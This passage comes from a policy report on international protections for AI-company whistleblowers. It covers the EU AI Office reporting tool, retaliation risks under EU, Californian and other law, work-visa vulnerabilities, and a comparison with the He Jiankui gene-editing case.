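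The committee had expected difficulty, noting that there was little interest in new mechanisms, partly because of a lack of money. It also thought a reporting route should cover emerging technologies in general, so AI employees might have been able to use it too if it had succeeded.

### Using the EU's tool from outside Europe

The closest thing to an international channel for AI is the EU's AI Act Whistleblower Tool. People who work outside the EU can use it, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by AIWI, which advised the AI Office on the tool's policies. An engineer in San Francisco can therefore report her American employer, but the AI Office can enforce the AI Act only if the act applies to the model, usually because the company offers it in Europe.

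Fewer people are protected from retaliation than can use the tool. AIWI explains that the EU Whistleblower Directive protects people whose contracts come under EU law. A company can't avoid this by choosing Californian law for the contract of an employee in Dublin, because EU rules preserve the basic protections of the country where she normally works. A temporary posting does not usually change which country that is. Everyone in the table works for an American AI company and can use the tool.

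| Where she works | Does the directive protect her? | What else might protect her report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin, on a local contract | Yes, if she reports a breach of EU law | She should not need anything else |
| San Francisco, on a three-month posting from Dublin | Probably | Californian law, but doubtfully |
| San Francisco | No | Californian law, but doubtfully |
| Dublin, on a three-month posting from San Francisco | Probably not | Californian law, but doubtfully |
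| London | No | British law, probably under strict conditions because the AI Office is not a British regulator |
| Singapore | No | Very little, because Singapore has long had only narrow protections, such as for people who report corruption |

California law is poorly suited to reports made to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 does not list the office as a recipient. Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, covers violations of US federal, state and local rules, so it would not help an engineer whose company had broken only the EU AI Act.

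Sending documents adds another risk, because the whistleblower immunity in American trade secret law does not mention foreign officials. If the engineer uploaded internal test results, her company might sue her. She would be safer describing the problem and letting the AI Office use its powers to obtain the documents. If the same facts suggested a breach of SB 53, she could also report them to California's attorney general. That report would be protected, but the company might claim it fired her for the European one.

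AIWI suggests that Americans might gain some protection through the SEC if their company misled its shareholders, though this requires a separate procedure. The SEC's programme has a similar gap for foreigners. According to AIWI, 20% of the programme's rewards in 2021 went to people outside the United States. But in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that its protection from retaliation did not cover Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer whom Siemens dismissed in China after he raised concerns about bribery.

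People outside the EU who use the AI Office's tool must therefore rely mainly on secrecy. Three of the office's staff receive all the reports, and they need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI adds that the office has committed to the reply deadlines that the directive sets for national authorities. These rules are good as written, but AIWI acknowledges that it cannot verify how they work in practice.

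An engineer at a Chinese company that offers its models in Europe could also use the tool, but she might break Chinese law by doing so, and the EU can offer her little protection beyond anonymity. China's Data Security Law forbids people in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval.

### Employees on work visas

A foreign employee in the United States can lose her right to stay along with her job. Many AI researchers there hold an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship. If the company dismisses her, she normally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave. An employee who transferred from the company's London office on an L-1 visa is in a worse position, because she cannot take that visa to another employer. Dismissal can also disrupt a company-sponsored application for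 permanent residence.

SB 53 does not distinguish between citizens and foreigners, so she would have the same claim as an American colleague. But she might have to pursue it from another continent, perhaps for years. The law allows an early court order, which could let her stay if a judge grants it within the 60 days.

American immigration rules already give some whistleblowers on work visas limited protection. If an employer retaliates against an H-1B worker for reporting a breach of the visa programme's rules, such as those on pay, officials may overlook a resulting lapse in her status when a new employer applies to sponsor her. Congress could extend this rule to employees who report dangers from AI.

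*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* suggests granting S visas to international AI whistleblowers. The United States reserves these visas for people who help it investigate crime or terrorism, issues at most 250 a year to such informants, and requires a law enforcement agency to apply. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law would not qualify unless Congress changed the criteria. Even if she qualified, the agency might take longer than 60 days to decide whether her information justified an application.

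### Where the comparison with gene editing fails

The people who knew about He Jiankui's plans could be surer than an AI lab employee that the conduct they might report was unacceptable. Chen and colleagues describe opposition to using heritable gene editing in patients as nearly universal at the time. The organisers of a 2023 summit in London still considered it unacceptable for the time being, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Medical advances and ethical dilemmas in human genome editing*.

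The agreement was not complete. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies had concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, and He Jiankui claimed to have met them all. Borham and colleagues describe South African guidelines from 2024 that anticipated the possible use of heritable editing in patients. The country's research ethics council revoked the guidelines in July 2025 after criticism. Even so, an official who received a report about He Jiankui could have started with the simple factual question of whether anyone had implanted an edited embryo.

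AI engineers often disagree about how dangerous a model is, and an international body would have no agreed standard for deciding between them. It could more easily handle a report that a company had hidden the theft of its model's weights. The lack of an agreed standard is a milder problem for scientists. *Governing with public engagement* asks whether they should report only illegal or unethical research, or also work that is dangerous or frivolous.

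He Jiankui's plans also reached many outsiders because he wanted their advice and, in some cases, their help in finding investors. AI companies tell far fewer outsiders about unreleased models and usually bind those outsiders to secrecy. An international AI channel would therefore depend mostly on employees, who would know more than He Jiankui's acquaintances did but would also have more to lose. An AI engineer could lose her salary, equity and perhaps her visa, whereas Mello risked an advisory post.

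In other respects, an international channel would be easier to run for AI. CRISPR is cheap and fairly easy to use, so laboratories in many countries could attempt what He Jiankui did. Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, and most of them want European customers. The EU can fine an American developer that breaks the AI Act, whereas WHO could only have appealed to the Chinese government.

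*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* also raises the idea of an international whistleblower programme. It would support future agreements between countries to avoid a race in which each neglects safety to get ahead. A government might sign such an agreement and secretly break it, and employees could be among the few people who knew. The programme could not simply forward their reports to national authorities, as the National Academies proposed for gene editing, because those authorities might be breaking the agreement themselves. It would need its own investigators, and other member countries would have to be willing to take in whistleblowers who could no longer safely stay in their own country.
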